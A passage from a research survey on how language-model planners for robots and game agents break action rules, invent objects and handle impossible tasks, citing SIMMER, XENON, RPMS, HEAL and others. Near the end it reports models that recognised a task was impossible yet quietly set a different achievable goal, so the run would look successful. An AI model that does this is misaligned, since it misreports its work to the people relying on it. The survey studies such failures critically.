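- In a block-stacking task where the robot can lift only one block at a time, GPT-4 moved a whole stack.
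- In a household task, it picked up a pizza that the robot can't pick up.
- In a tyre-changing task, it fetched a jack that didn't exist, which is a contextually infeasible directive.
- In all six versions of a puzzle about swapping nodes in a network, it made an illegal swap or placement.

NL2Plan, the system Gestrin and colleagues built, uses the same GPT-4 to write each action's preconditions and effects separately, then passes these rules to a classical planner. It solved 10 of the 15 tasks. Gestrin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 reasons better about each action in isolation. If so, a language-model planner may break a rule that it could have stated correctly if asked.

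However, the comparison changes several things at once. NL2Plan's prompts include worked examples and rounds of feedback, and a search algorithm writes the plan instead of GPT-4. The researchers also added missing actions and object types by hand for the harder household and tyre tasks. Six of the 15 tasks come from one puzzle, so the score of 2 is a rough guide to GPT-4's planning in general.

### Failures with the rules in the prompt

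A planner can break rules it has been given. For *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, based on recipes from wikiHow and Instructables. They used GPT-5.4 to extract the actions and objects and to draft most of the rules, then corrected the output by hand. Six models wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks, from custard yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes.

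The prompt listed every object's state and location and every action's preconditions and effects. It also stated that the agent can hold only one object at a time and must open a container before taking anything out, so a model that broke one of these rules did so despite having been given it.

Lu and colleagues distinguish immediate failures, which violate a precondition, from latent failures, which violate none but spoil the result or leave a hazard. The results with the plain prompt were:

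| Model | Plans without errors | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 66% | 32% | 1.97 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 74% | 56% | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 85% | 29% | 2.64 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 96% | 48% | 4.88 | 1.66 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 99% | 46% | 4.42 | 1.73 |
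| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99% | 52% | 5.44 | 1.09 |

They trace the immediate failures to four causes:

- **The agent's body.** The plan ignores physical limits, for example by grabbing an egg while the agent is holding a bowl, or slicing a lemon before it has picked up a knife. This was the most common cause.
- **The state of objects.** The plan opens a fridge that is already open, pours from an empty container, or looks for an object where it no longer is.
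- **Affordances.** The plan uses an object in a way its properties rule out, such as chopping a liquid or pouring a solid.
- **Invention.** The plan uses an object or action that the kitchen doesn't contain. This was a small share of the failures.

Immediate failures clustered in certain plans more than chance would predict. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.75 failures per plan, which would have left about 17% of plans with none if failures had fallen at random, but 26% had none. For Gemini 3 Flash, the expected share was about 14% and the actual share was 34%. Harder recipes, or early mistakes that led to later ones, could explain this clustering. A formula that assumes independent errors would underestimate how many plans succeed.

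When an action breaks a rule, SIMMER's checker continues through the plan, and its published algorithm still applies the action's effects. If a plan slices a lemon without a knife, for example, the lemon is still recorded as sliced. This lets the checker examine the rest of the plan, but it tests later lines against a state the agent could never have reached. The number of failures per plan is therefore an imperfect estimate of how often a working agent would get stuck.

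### Failures that block nothing

Latent failures matter for agents that replan only when something goes wrong, because nothing tells them to replan. Lu and colleagues sort these failures into three groups:

- **Spreading states.** The agent slices raw chicken on a board and then uses the same board for salad vegetables. Each action is allowed, but bacteria have moved from the chicken to the salad. This was the most common group.
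- **Unstated preconditions.** The agent cracks a dirty egg without washing the shell. Recipes rarely mention this step, much as they rarely mention opening the fridge.
- **Neglect after the goal.** The agent serves the dish and leaves the oven on or the fridge open.

Two annotators independently sorted the failures and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.716). They disagreed mainly on cases where a spreading state and an unstated precondition had both contributed to the failure.

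Only some latent failures are reversible. A cook who forgets to salt the soup can add salt later, but replanning cannot remove bacteria from a contaminated salad. About half of the latent failures from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were irreversible, compared with nearly all of those from Claude Opus 4.6.

These failures are weaker evidence than the immediate ones that the models ignored rules they were given. The plain prompt included instructions to satisfy preconditions and complete the task, but no explicit ones about food safety. A model with knowledge of contamination could still have treated it as irrelevant to the exercise. The checker detects contamination only because its designers chose to track it.

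A precondition checker can't find such errors, so a designer might instead look for departures from an efficient plan. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring people as they do household tasks, includes a monitor that replans after an unexpected action and raises an alarm if the remaining plan is longer than it should be. The monitor raised alarms in 62% of error-free episodes, because people often do a task correctly without taking the shortest route.

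### State prediction and feedback

Lu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the failures. In their own method, counterfactual foresight, they prompt the model to check, before committing to each step, what the agent is holding, whether the preconditions hold, what will change, and whether the step could create a hazard. If a check fails, the model revises the step. Another method, Self-Refine, has the model draft a plan and then correct it using a checklist. Neither method gives the model information from the simulator.

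Two other methods, ReAct and Inner Monologue, let the model see the updated state after every step and choose what to do next. With GPT-5.4, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Examples of latent failures in the prompt | 1.06 | 0.64 | 32% |
| Self-Refine | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
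| Counterfactual foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

Feedback after each step nearly eliminated immediate failures, because the checker reports every unmet precondition. But with this feedback, ReAct produced fewer error-free plans than the plain prompt did. The checker did not report contamination, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions added during replanning created more chances for it.

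Foresight combines instructions to track the state with safety checks. When Lu and colleagues kept only the state-tracking instructions, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, while latent failures stayed at about 1.1. Keeping only the safety checks halved latent failures to 0.55 but barely changed immediate failures. The safety checks name specific hazards, such as using one cutting board for raw protein and vegetables, so part of the improvement comes from telling the model which unstated rules matter.

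Extra reasoning may also have contributed to the rise from 13% to 54%. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the plain prompt and at high effort with the foresight prompt. Claude Opus 4.6, which rose from 11% to 52%, also had extended thinking turned on only for foresight. Among the other models, whose settings stayed the same, DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 1% to 26% and Gemini 3 Flash from 17% to 24%, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B didn't improve on this measure. The prompt alone can evidently help some models, but these figures don't separate its effect on GPT-5.4 from that of the extra reasoning.

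The low reasoning effort may also explain many of the plain-prompt errors. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models did better, so a planner allowed to reason at length might have made far fewer of the errors about full hands and open fridges, even with the plain prompt.

### Repairing plans in a simulator

A simulator can also correct a plan before the agent acts on it. *LookPlanGraph* (Onishchenko, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) places one between a planner and a simulated home or office. The planner proposes one action at a time, and the simulator checks it against a record of the rooms, furniture and objects. If the action names something that doesn't exist, the simulator returns a message and the planner tries again. If the action only lacks an obvious earlier step, the simulator adds it, such as opening a closed container before the agent picks up the apple inside.

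Plans succeeded on about 18 of 29 office tasks (62%) with these corrections and about 7 (24%) without them. A plan counted as a failure if it contained any infeasible action, so removing the corrections was bound to lower the score. But the share of objects and furniture left in the right place or state also fell, from 73% to 40%. Many of the uncorrected plans therefore broke a rule and also failed to do the job.

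The repairs depend on the accuracy of the simulator's record. In one VirtualHome test, Onishchenko and colleagues moved objects in half of the tasks, and the agent had to update its record with a vision-language model. It succeeded on 60% of tasks with Llama 3.2, and on 92% when the researchers supplied correct information about the objects instead.

Other mistakes break no rule that a simulator could enforce. When asked to clean a coffee room after a party, the planner failed to distinguish a reusable metal cup from disposable paper ones and chose to throw the metal cup away. A simulator would allow this because the metal cup fits in the bin. The planner also sometimes repeated an invalid request, such as searching for an object it had already found. The system stops after three infeasible actions in a row.

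Onishchenko and colleagues also tried the system in a real office, where it completed 12 of 15 tasks. A person carried out each action, so the planner had a very capable controller. Other researchers have sent precondition errors back to planners that direct physical robots, whose controllers can also fail.

### Newer models

SIMMER's runs date from March 2026, and the models in the Embodied Agent Interface are older. *TaskGround* (2026) reports testing GPT-5 with prompts that described the complete household scene rather than just the relevant objects. GPT-5 succeeded on between 26% and 46% of tasks, depending on the simulator and type of task, compared with 5% to 32% for GPT-4o. It did better with a method that first picked out the relevant part of the scene, so some of its failures came from difficulty finding the right information.

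*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026) checks plans and executed actions against a PDDL model hidden from the language model. It reports little evidence that prompting strategies or agent designs give LLM-based agents planning competence. SIMMER's gains from a better prompt can be consistent with this finding, since a prompt can remove many violations without making a model a reliable planner. Even with foresight, GPT-5.4 made an error in 46% of its cooking plans.

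*EmbodiedLab* (2026) covers more recent models, but in a different kind of test. Each model views a workbench through three cameras and operates a robot through tool calls. With direct control of the robot, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36%. These rates can't be compared with the share of written plans that violate a precondition, because a run can fail when the model runs out of time, stops without submitting an answer, or submits an inaccurate one.

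### From a violation to a timeout

Passing a checker means only that the plan broke none of the checker's rules. The checker in *SAGE* (2026) tracks five things: where the agent has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. It doesn't track contamination, so it would pass the plan for the contaminated salad. *TESS* (2026) uses a language model to write the rules, and a manual inspection found that some of them let an agent pick up another object when both hands were full, or switch on an appliance that wasn't plugged in.

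Even a careful rulebook can differ from the environment it describes. *SCOPE* (2026) runs each plan through a PDDL checker and then through a household simulator. Some plans pass the checker but fail in the simulator, for instance because the agent can't find the object. The rules would probably differ even more from a physical robot's environment. Because PDDL leaves out the controller's limits, these tests can't identify directives that are beyond the controller's skills.

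A violation also doesn't always mean that a controller would fail. A plan that includes "take the milk" without "open the fridge" breaks a precondition in VirtualHome, but a controller trained to fetch things from fridges might open the door anyway. The missing step is an error only relative to the actions VirtualHome's designers chose, and a learned controller may cover several of those actions with one skill.

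The violation count doesn't measure lost time either. SIMMER counts trying to open an open fridge and trying to grab an egg with a full hand as one immediate failure each. A scripted skill for opening the fridge could return at once because the fridge is already open. With the egg, a robot might report an error, drop what it was holding, or keep reaching until the directive timed out. If each directive had a 30-second cap, 1.75 immediate failures per plan could waste anywhere from almost no time to about 52 seconds, not counting replanning time.

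## Experiments that supply, withhold or change the domain rules

A planner may break a rule because it doesn't have the rule or because it fails to apply it, and counting broken rules doesn't show which. Supplying the rule addresses the first problem, while the second needs more reasoning time, a checker or a better record of the state.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing only the rules the planner is given and keeping the model, tasks and controller the same. If adding the rules to the prompt sharply reduces failures, the planner probably lacked them, but if the failures continue, it has trouble applying them. Researchers can also change the environment so that what the model learned in training is wrong.

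### How well a small model knows Minecraft

XENON, the Minecraft agent that Lee and colleagues built, starts from a language model's predictions about the game. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, a list of 67 items to obtain. For each item, the model predicted the required items and quantities, using the known requirements of similar items as examples. If it named an item that wasn't on the list, it predicted that item's requirements too. The predictions form a dependency graph, in which an arrow labelled 3 from "iron ingot" to "iron pickaxe" means that the pickaxe takes three ingots.

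The predicted graph grew to 75 items and contained many errors:

- The model named the right set of required items for 23% of items, and also got the quantities right for only 8%.
- It left out a required item in 57% of cases and included an unnecessary one in 57%.
- About 8% of the items don't exist in the game, and 23% depended on one of these invented items.

A plan based on this graph would contain many domain-ignorant directives. Larger models probably know more about Minecraft, so these figures describe a small planner rather than language models in general.

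### How XENON corrects the graph

XENON plans by working backward through the graph from the goal, skipping anything already in the inventory. The language model only has to choose whether to mine, craft or smelt each item. The controller then tries the directive, and XENON uses its report of success or failure as follows:

1. **Record what worked.** When the agent first obtains an item, it replaces the predicted requirements with the ones it observed. For crafting and smelting, these are the items that the action used up. For mining, it records the best pickaxe in the inventory, which may be better than the minimum.
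2. **Rule out actions that fail.** The agent counts successes and failures for each action on each item. It rules out an action when failures outnumber successes by at least two, a margin that allows for some bad luck. The language model then chooses from the remaining actions.
3. **Blame the requirements.** If mining, crafting and smelting have all failed, XENON concludes that the requirements are wrong. For an item it has never obtained, this takes six failures. It then clears the item's action record, because the right action may have failed only for lack of materials.
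4. **Guess new requirements.** XENON finds the three items with the most similar names among those it has obtained, and combines their requirements. It asks for larger quantities after each further revision.
5. **Suspect an invented item.** After repeated revisions, XENON stops treating the item as a requirement for anything else. In case the item is real, it later tries again with eight of every material it has ever used in crafting.

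If the controller can't carry out a valid directive, XENON may discard correct requirements in the third step. The procedure also slows down as the number of possible actions grows. With a perfect controller, learning took about 1,400 steps for three actions and about 10,000 for 45.

### Planning with better rules

Lee and colleagues let XENON learn for 400 episodes in MineRL, a Minecraft research platform, with the learned controller STEVE-1. Its final graph was correct for about 60% of the 67 items. An agent that never corrected its predictions reached about 40%, as did one that asked the language model to correct them. With Mineflayer's more capable scripted skills, XENON reached about 90%, while the other two stayed near 40%.

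They then measured how often XENON obtained items of each type when it planned from different graphs:

| Graph | Stall detector | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond | Gold | Armour | Redstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Off | 54% | 38% | 9% | 29% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned | Off | 82% | 79% | 45% | 59% | 68% | 21% | 0% |
| Learned | On | 85% | 81% | 46% | 64% | 74% | 28% | 0% |
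| True | On | 95% | 93% | 83% | 75% | 73% | 61% | 75% |

Every row uses the same language model and controller, so the large gains from one graph to the next are good evidence that missing rules caused many of the failures. The predicted graph also included knowledge from three human-written plans, for a diamond, an iron sword and a golden sword, which may explain why the diamond and gold tasks started out ahead of the iron tasks.

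XENON never learned the redstone recipes in MineRL because the language model's first guesses were entirely wrong and the controller, STEVE-1, couldn't gather eight of every material for another try. A weak controller can therefore prevent an agent from discovering the rules as well as from carrying out its directives.

The stall detector added between 1 and 7 percentage points outside the redstone group. It can free a stuck character, but a character without the right recipe will still fail.

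Planners can fail even when they are given the correct rules. Lee and colleagues also ran Optimus-1, another Minecraft agent, with the same 7-billion-parameter model and the true graph. It succeeded on 34% of tasks overall, compared with XENON's 79%. Optimus-1 has the model write the whole plan at once. In 44% of its failed runs, the model left out a required item that the prompt had listed, and in 37% it chose the wrong action for an item. The graph doesn't specify actions, so the wrong choices could still reflect missing knowledge, but the omissions can't. XENON prompts the model for one action at a time and made almost no errors of either kind.

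XENON also outperformed agents with much larger planners. It succeeded on 54% of tasks with its learned graph, while the published results for Optimus-1 and Optimus-2, using GPT-4V and the true graph, were 43% and 45%. These agents differ in more than their planners, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model plans better than a large one. Optimus-1 itself did better with the larger model, succeeding on 43% of tasks compared with 34% for the smaller one.

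These MineRL results depend on the extra ore. At the normal ore frequency, even a planner that always produced a correct plan obtained iron items in only 27% of attempts and never obtained diamond or gold items.

### Changing the game

A planner that succeeds in ordinary Minecraft may be relying on its training data. Lee and colleagues therefore altered the rules in MC-TextWorld, where every valid directive succeeds. For some items, they replaced one required material with a random one. For others, they changed the action, so the agent had to mine or smelt something players normally craft.

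XENON's graph was about 97% correct after 3,000 steps, however many rules they changed. Lee and colleagues then replaced parts of its correction method with the language model's own corrections, or with none:

| Requirements corrected by | Actions corrected by | Ordinary rules | Altered requirements | Altered actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | XENON | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| XENON | Language model | 93% | 93% | 12% |
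| XENON | Nothing | 84% | 84% | 12% |
| Language model | XENON | 57% | 30% | 57% |
| Nothing | XENON | 53% | 13% | 53% |

Under the ordinary rules, the model corrected some of its action choices, raising accuracy from 84% to 93%. With altered requirements, its corrections raised accuracy from 13% to 30%. They made no difference when the right action contradicted the normal game.

In another test, the rules changed halfway through and the agent learned which seven items were affected, but not the new rules. An agent that relied on the model's own corrections relearned 80% of the altered requirements and none of the altered actions, while XENON relearned all of both. The model could therefore correct some outdated rules, especially when the outdated ones were identified.

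### Repeating a mistake after it fails

Lee and colleagues print several of a language model's attempts to correct itself. The model had predicted that charcoal requires eight oak logs. After an attempt failed, its prompt listed the failed requirements, the inventory and the requirements of three similar items, but the model again predicted eight oak logs. For an iron nugget, it twice predicted one iron ore and a crafting table, although the character already had iron ingots, which can be crafted into nuggets.

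Asking the model to explain a failure didn't always help. After "mine iron nugget" failed, the model wrote that the character had no iron ore or diamond ore, although the inventory in its prompt listed two iron ore. The model then chose to mine iron nuggets again.

A more systematic test gave the model the true requirements for redstone items and 300 steps to obtain one. The model failed in every episode, with or without self-correction, because it kept choosing wrong actions. It succeeded in every episode when XENON removed repeatedly failing actions from its options. Removing a failed action may therefore work better than describing the failure to the model.

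Self-correction helped more in a simpler text game about cooking, where the agent had to find the right tool and command for each recipe step. Success rose from 9% without correction to 75% when the model corrected itself, and XENON reached 100%.

All these repeated errors come from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and none of the tests measures how often a frontier model repeats a failed directive in Minecraft. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) is more favourable to self-correction, based partly on puzzles with misleading names. But its prompts describe the available actions, so the model can check its plan against them. A planner in an unfamiliar game may have no comparable description to use.

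### Adding rules and memories

Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *RPMS*, supplied the rules in writing. They ran tests on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld's text game, where an agent that breaks a precondition usually sees only "Nothing happens". The language model chooses each text command itself, without a separate controller, and has 50 steps per task.

The rulebook has three layers. General rules include checking preconditions and trying something else after repeated failures. Household rules cover where to look for objects and the usual order of steps. Environment rules cover the game's peculiarities. For example, "heat" works while the agent is holding the food, so it shouldn't put the food in the microwave first.

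Yuan and colleagues also recorded successes and failures from earlier tasks. Before the agent reuses a memory, a filter checks whether its hands were full or empty at the time, and whether that matches the present. If a memory conflicts with a written rule, the rule takes priority. With Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Prompt includes | Success | Runs that reached the 50-step limit | Runs that ended early in failure |
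|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% | 86 | 0 |
| Memories | 41% | 79 | 0 |
| Rules | 51% | 27 | 39 |
| Rules and memories | 60% | 18 | 36 |

The rules had a larger effect than the memories, and their gain over the plain prompt is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). With the rules, the planner solved 36 tasks that it had failed with the plain prompt but failed 16 that it had solved, so total failures fell from 86 to 66. About two-thirds fewer runs hit the step limit, but many of the others now ended early after a wrong action, so counting timeouts alone would exaggerate the improvement.

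This tests more than the effect of missing preconditions. The rulebook also includes search advice and an outline of how to heat an object and put it away, which nearly gives the agent a plan. The complete system also records the agent's location and what it is holding, which the model has to track itself when given only the plain prompt.

One successful run shows that the rules can be hard to apply. The agent tried to open the fridge from the middle of the room, and nothing happened. According to its prompt, this response means that a precondition is unmet, but the model picked the wrong precondition. It inferred that the fridge must already be open, tried to take an apple from it, and then concluded that the apple wasn't there.

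Memories without rules were unreliable. They raised success from 33% to 71% on tasks that involve putting an object somewhere, but lowered it from 10 of 18 to 2 of 18 on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp. When the prompt included both memories and rules, with nothing to resolve conflicts between them, overall success was 48%, slightly below the 51% for rules alone.

Larger models needed less help, reaching 72% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 87% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) with the plain prompt. The complete system raised these figures to 88% and 99%. Yuan and colleagues didn't separate the effects of rules and memories for these models.

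GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. Its average score out of 100 was 45 with neither memories nor rules, 46 with memories alone, 51 with rules alone and 54 with both. One of the rules concerns the command "focus on", which ends the task with a score of −100 if the agent names the wrong object. A model would be unlikely to guess this from general knowledge of science.

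### Withholding the rules in Crafter

In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025) started with a well-informed planner and then removed its information. They had a large language model read part of the code for the game Crafter and the paper that introduced it, then extract a graph of 22 subgoals and a set of facts about the game's objects. The graph shows, for example, that collecting iron requires a stone pickaxe.

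A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then plans in three roles. In the first, it proposes three plans of three subgoals each. In the second, it checks each subgoal's prerequisites against the graph and the player's state, and ranks the plans. In the third, it rewrites the best plan if necessary. The final plan is an input to a controller that is still learning to play, and the controller receives a small extra reward for completing the plan's subgoals.

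Fan and colleagues report a score based on the success rates for all 22 achievements, averaged so that rare ones count heavily. After a million training steps, the main results were:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 17.6% |
| Without object facts | 16.4% |
| Passages of text instead of the graph and facts | 15.8% |
| All the information, but one model writes the plan in one go | 15.4% |
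| Without the graph | 14.8% |
| Without the second role, which checks the plans | 13.9% |
| Without the graph or object facts | 13.1% |

Removing the rules lowered performance, and removing the check on the plans lowered it almost as much. The planner evidently needed both the rules and a separate step to apply them. A similar controller with no language-model planner scored 14.9% in published results, so a planner without the rules may be no better than no planner. However, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was often more than one percentage point.

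Fan and colleagues also tried larger planning models. Their system performed about equally well at every size, while two rival systems without the graph improved with larger models. This fits the idea that a larger model can supply some of the missing rules from its own knowledge.

The Crafter results don't measure how often the planner issued an infeasible directive. The controller can also ignore a bad plan, so an infeasible directive does less harm than it would with a controller that pursues each directive until a timeout.

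### Giving the rules without familiar names

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand can hold one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. PlanBench is a set of planning tests that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. Its Blocksworld prompts state these rules in full, as *ARBOR* (2026) shows, but a model could still rely on what it has read about stacking objects.

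Mystery Blocksworld removes that help by giving the actions unrelated names while keeping the puzzle the same. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists a version that names them "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". Another version uses nonsense words such as "tltezi". The model still receives every precondition and effect, so a failure can't come from a missing rule.

Early language models failed almost completely when researchers disguised the names. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) notes that standard models failed even on ordinary Blocksworld problems with more than a few blocks, because these required tracking the state over many dependent steps.

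Later models have done much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested 360 new tasks from eight planning domains, some with hundreds of blocks. Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt, with no tools. A validation program checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings:

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
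|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a disguised puzzle from its structure, so its training may still have helped. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and in those it solved only seven fewer tasks with disguised names than with ordinary ones. It also used many more reasoning tokens on disguised tasks, so meaningful names apparently reduced the reasoning it needed but were not essential. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro also continued to perform well on disguised problems.

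Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the terms in a set of Blocksworld problems. A language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with complete renaming. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold.

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini-3-flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems on its own, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%. GPT-5.4 reached 100% when it translated each problem into PDDL and a classical planner found the plan. On its own, GPT-5.4 also solved only 21% of a set of delivery problems with ordinary names, so Mystery Blocksworld's disguised names can't be its only difficulty.

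Without a planner, GPT-5-mini averaged 77% across La Malfa and colleagues' four PlanBench tests, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap, since GPT-5.4 is the newer and larger model. The gap may reflect how much reasoning each model did. The grading may also have contributed, since GPT-5-mini judged the answers against a reference plan and could have rejected valid alternatives.

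### Can language models plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves but can help other systems plan. On this view, a model produces text that resembles a plan, but nothing ensures that each action's preconditions hold. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a plan and an outside verifier checks it.

The early failures on Mystery Blocksworld support this position, because changing the names shouldn't have mattered so much if a model could reason from the stated rules. GPT-4.1's fall from 20 solved tasks to none is a later example. GPT-5.4's improvement with a classical planner shows that outside help can still make a large difference.

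Corrêa and colleagues argue instead that frontier models can now solve planning problems without relying on familiar words, and they attribute GPT-5's progress largely to training for reasoning. Their results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only imitate plans they have seen. La Malfa and colleagues found that adding an outside planner left Gemini-3-flash's success rate on Mystery Blocksworld almost unchanged, which is evidence against the claim that language models generally need one.

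Some planners may fail to use domain rules they have already learned. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that a model's internal activity can distinguish valid actions from invalid ones even when its output probabilities don't. The paper studied models trained on valid plans, so the finding may not apply to zero-shot planners.

A verifier is useful even when a language model plans well, because the model can still return an invalid plan. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can't guarantee a valid plan, and they used a validator to discard the invalid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, fewer than the 126 failed by the classical planner Scorpion Maidu. But a classical planner that runs out of time normally returns no plan, while a language model that fails may return an invalid one. In an embodied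 agent without a verifier, the controller would receive that plan as an infeasible directive.

A verifier also needs the right rules. The planning tests provide every rule and the complete starting state, but a planner in an unfamiliar game may have neither. A verifier based on the graph that Qwen2.5-VL-7B predicted for Minecraft would have had the wrong required items for 77% of the items it covered, so it would have rejected some sound directives and approved some impossible ones. XENON avoids this problem by learning the rules from what happens in the game, but the controller has to spend time on failed directives for it to learn.

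## Tests of whether planners notice an impossible task

A planner that has all the right rules can still receive an impossible task, such as making tea in a kitchen without a cup. To test whether planners notice, researchers describe or show a scene, give the planner a task that the scene rules out, and check whether it declines or plans anyway. The tea example comes from *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which counts a task as unsolvable if something necessary is missing and the planner can't recover it with the supplied information and tools. A planner that goes ahead will usually issue contextually infeasible directives, because the missing object would be ordinary in another home.

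### Four changes to a household prompt

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) built 2,574 test prompts for *HEAL* from the VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR tasks that Li and colleagues had used. Each prompt gives a task and a list of the objects in the scene. The model responds with goals, such as a book being inside a carton, rather than actions. In a complete agent, other components would turn these goals into actions, so an object the model invented would carry over into the directives.

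The researchers changed the original prompts in four ways:

- **Distractors.** GPT-4o added up to three absent objects to the wording of the task without changing its purpose. For example, the basket of clothes is now "past the microwave" in a home with no microwave.
- **Removal.** The researchers deleted an object that the task needs from the scene, such as the washing machine from a laundry task.
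- **Synonyms.** GPT-4o renamed the objects in the scene, so that "washing machine" became "washer".
- **Contradiction.** The researchers replaced the whole scene with objects from an unrelated one. The laundry task might now come with only a table and a plate.

After a removal or contradiction, the right answer is a refusal or an empty list of goals. Distractors and synonyms leave the task possible.

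Chakraborty and colleagues measured hallucination with CHAIR, the share of the objects in an answer that aren't in the scene. CHAIR can penalise short answers, so they also used POPE, which counts how many of the absent objects introduced by each change appear in the answer. The two scores can differ widely. When the scene contradicted the task in BEHAVIOR, 73% of the objects that Gemma 2 9B mentioned were absent from the scene, but it mentioned only 20% of the absent objects that POPE checks for.

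They tested 12 models. These are the CHAIR rates for seven of them in VirtualHome:

| Model | Original prompt | Distractors | Removal | Synonyms | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
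| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
| Mistral Large | 1.6% | 14.0% | 21.1% | 15.2% | 47.1% |

Every model did worst on contradictions except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did worse on synonyms. Synonym errors are less serious because a model that writes "washing machine" for "washer" has interpreted the task correctly, and software that matches similar names could fix the error.

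Invented objects were rare with the original prompts. They were also less common in BEHAVIOR than in VirtualHome. BEHAVIOR's task descriptions usually name the objects and where to put them, while in a VirtualHome task such as writing an email, the model has to work out that it needs a computer and keyboard.

### From a missing book to a goal

In one BEHAVIOR example, the task was to place "the books" into a carton for storage. The researchers had removed the book, leaving a floor, a shelf and the carton. The model responded with two goals: book 1 inside the carton and book 2 inside the carton. It had made up both identifiers in the simulator's format, apparently two because the instruction used the plural.

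Both goals would pass a format check because they use a permitted relation and a real carton. The agent would then need a directive such as "find book 1", which a learned controller might pursue until the time limit. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't carry out the goals, so HEAL doesn't measure the time lost.

Some models identified a problem with a task but still planned for it. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 received a laundry task in a scene with a table, a cupboard and a plate. In its reasoning, it wrote that the washing machine wasn't listed and that this was a problem, then suggested that the machine was implied.

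A planner can also respond to an impossible task by setting a different goal that involves only objects that are present. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, a model set the goal of turning on the shower. When asked to pick up and stroke a cat, a model wrote that there was no cat and that the goal couldn't be fulfilled, then set a goal of picking up some clothes. A controller could achieve either goal and report success, so a timeout wouldn't reveal the mistake.

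For five of the larger models, Chakraborty and colleagues measured what share of the answers without hallucinations were refusals or empty. When the scene contradicted the task, the share was 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and below 20% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. When they removed a single object, the highest share was 20%. They treat 100% as ideal in both cases, which seems too strict for some removals, because some people would still want their clothes washed if only the soap were missing.

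Feedback helped only partly. The researchers told three smaller models which objects the scene lacked and asked for a revised answer. When the scene contradicted the task, the revised answers still mentioned 25–42% of the absent objects, compared with 66–71% before the feedback. When they were told only that the answer didn't match the scene, the models still mentioned 55–61%.

### Unsolvable crafting tasks

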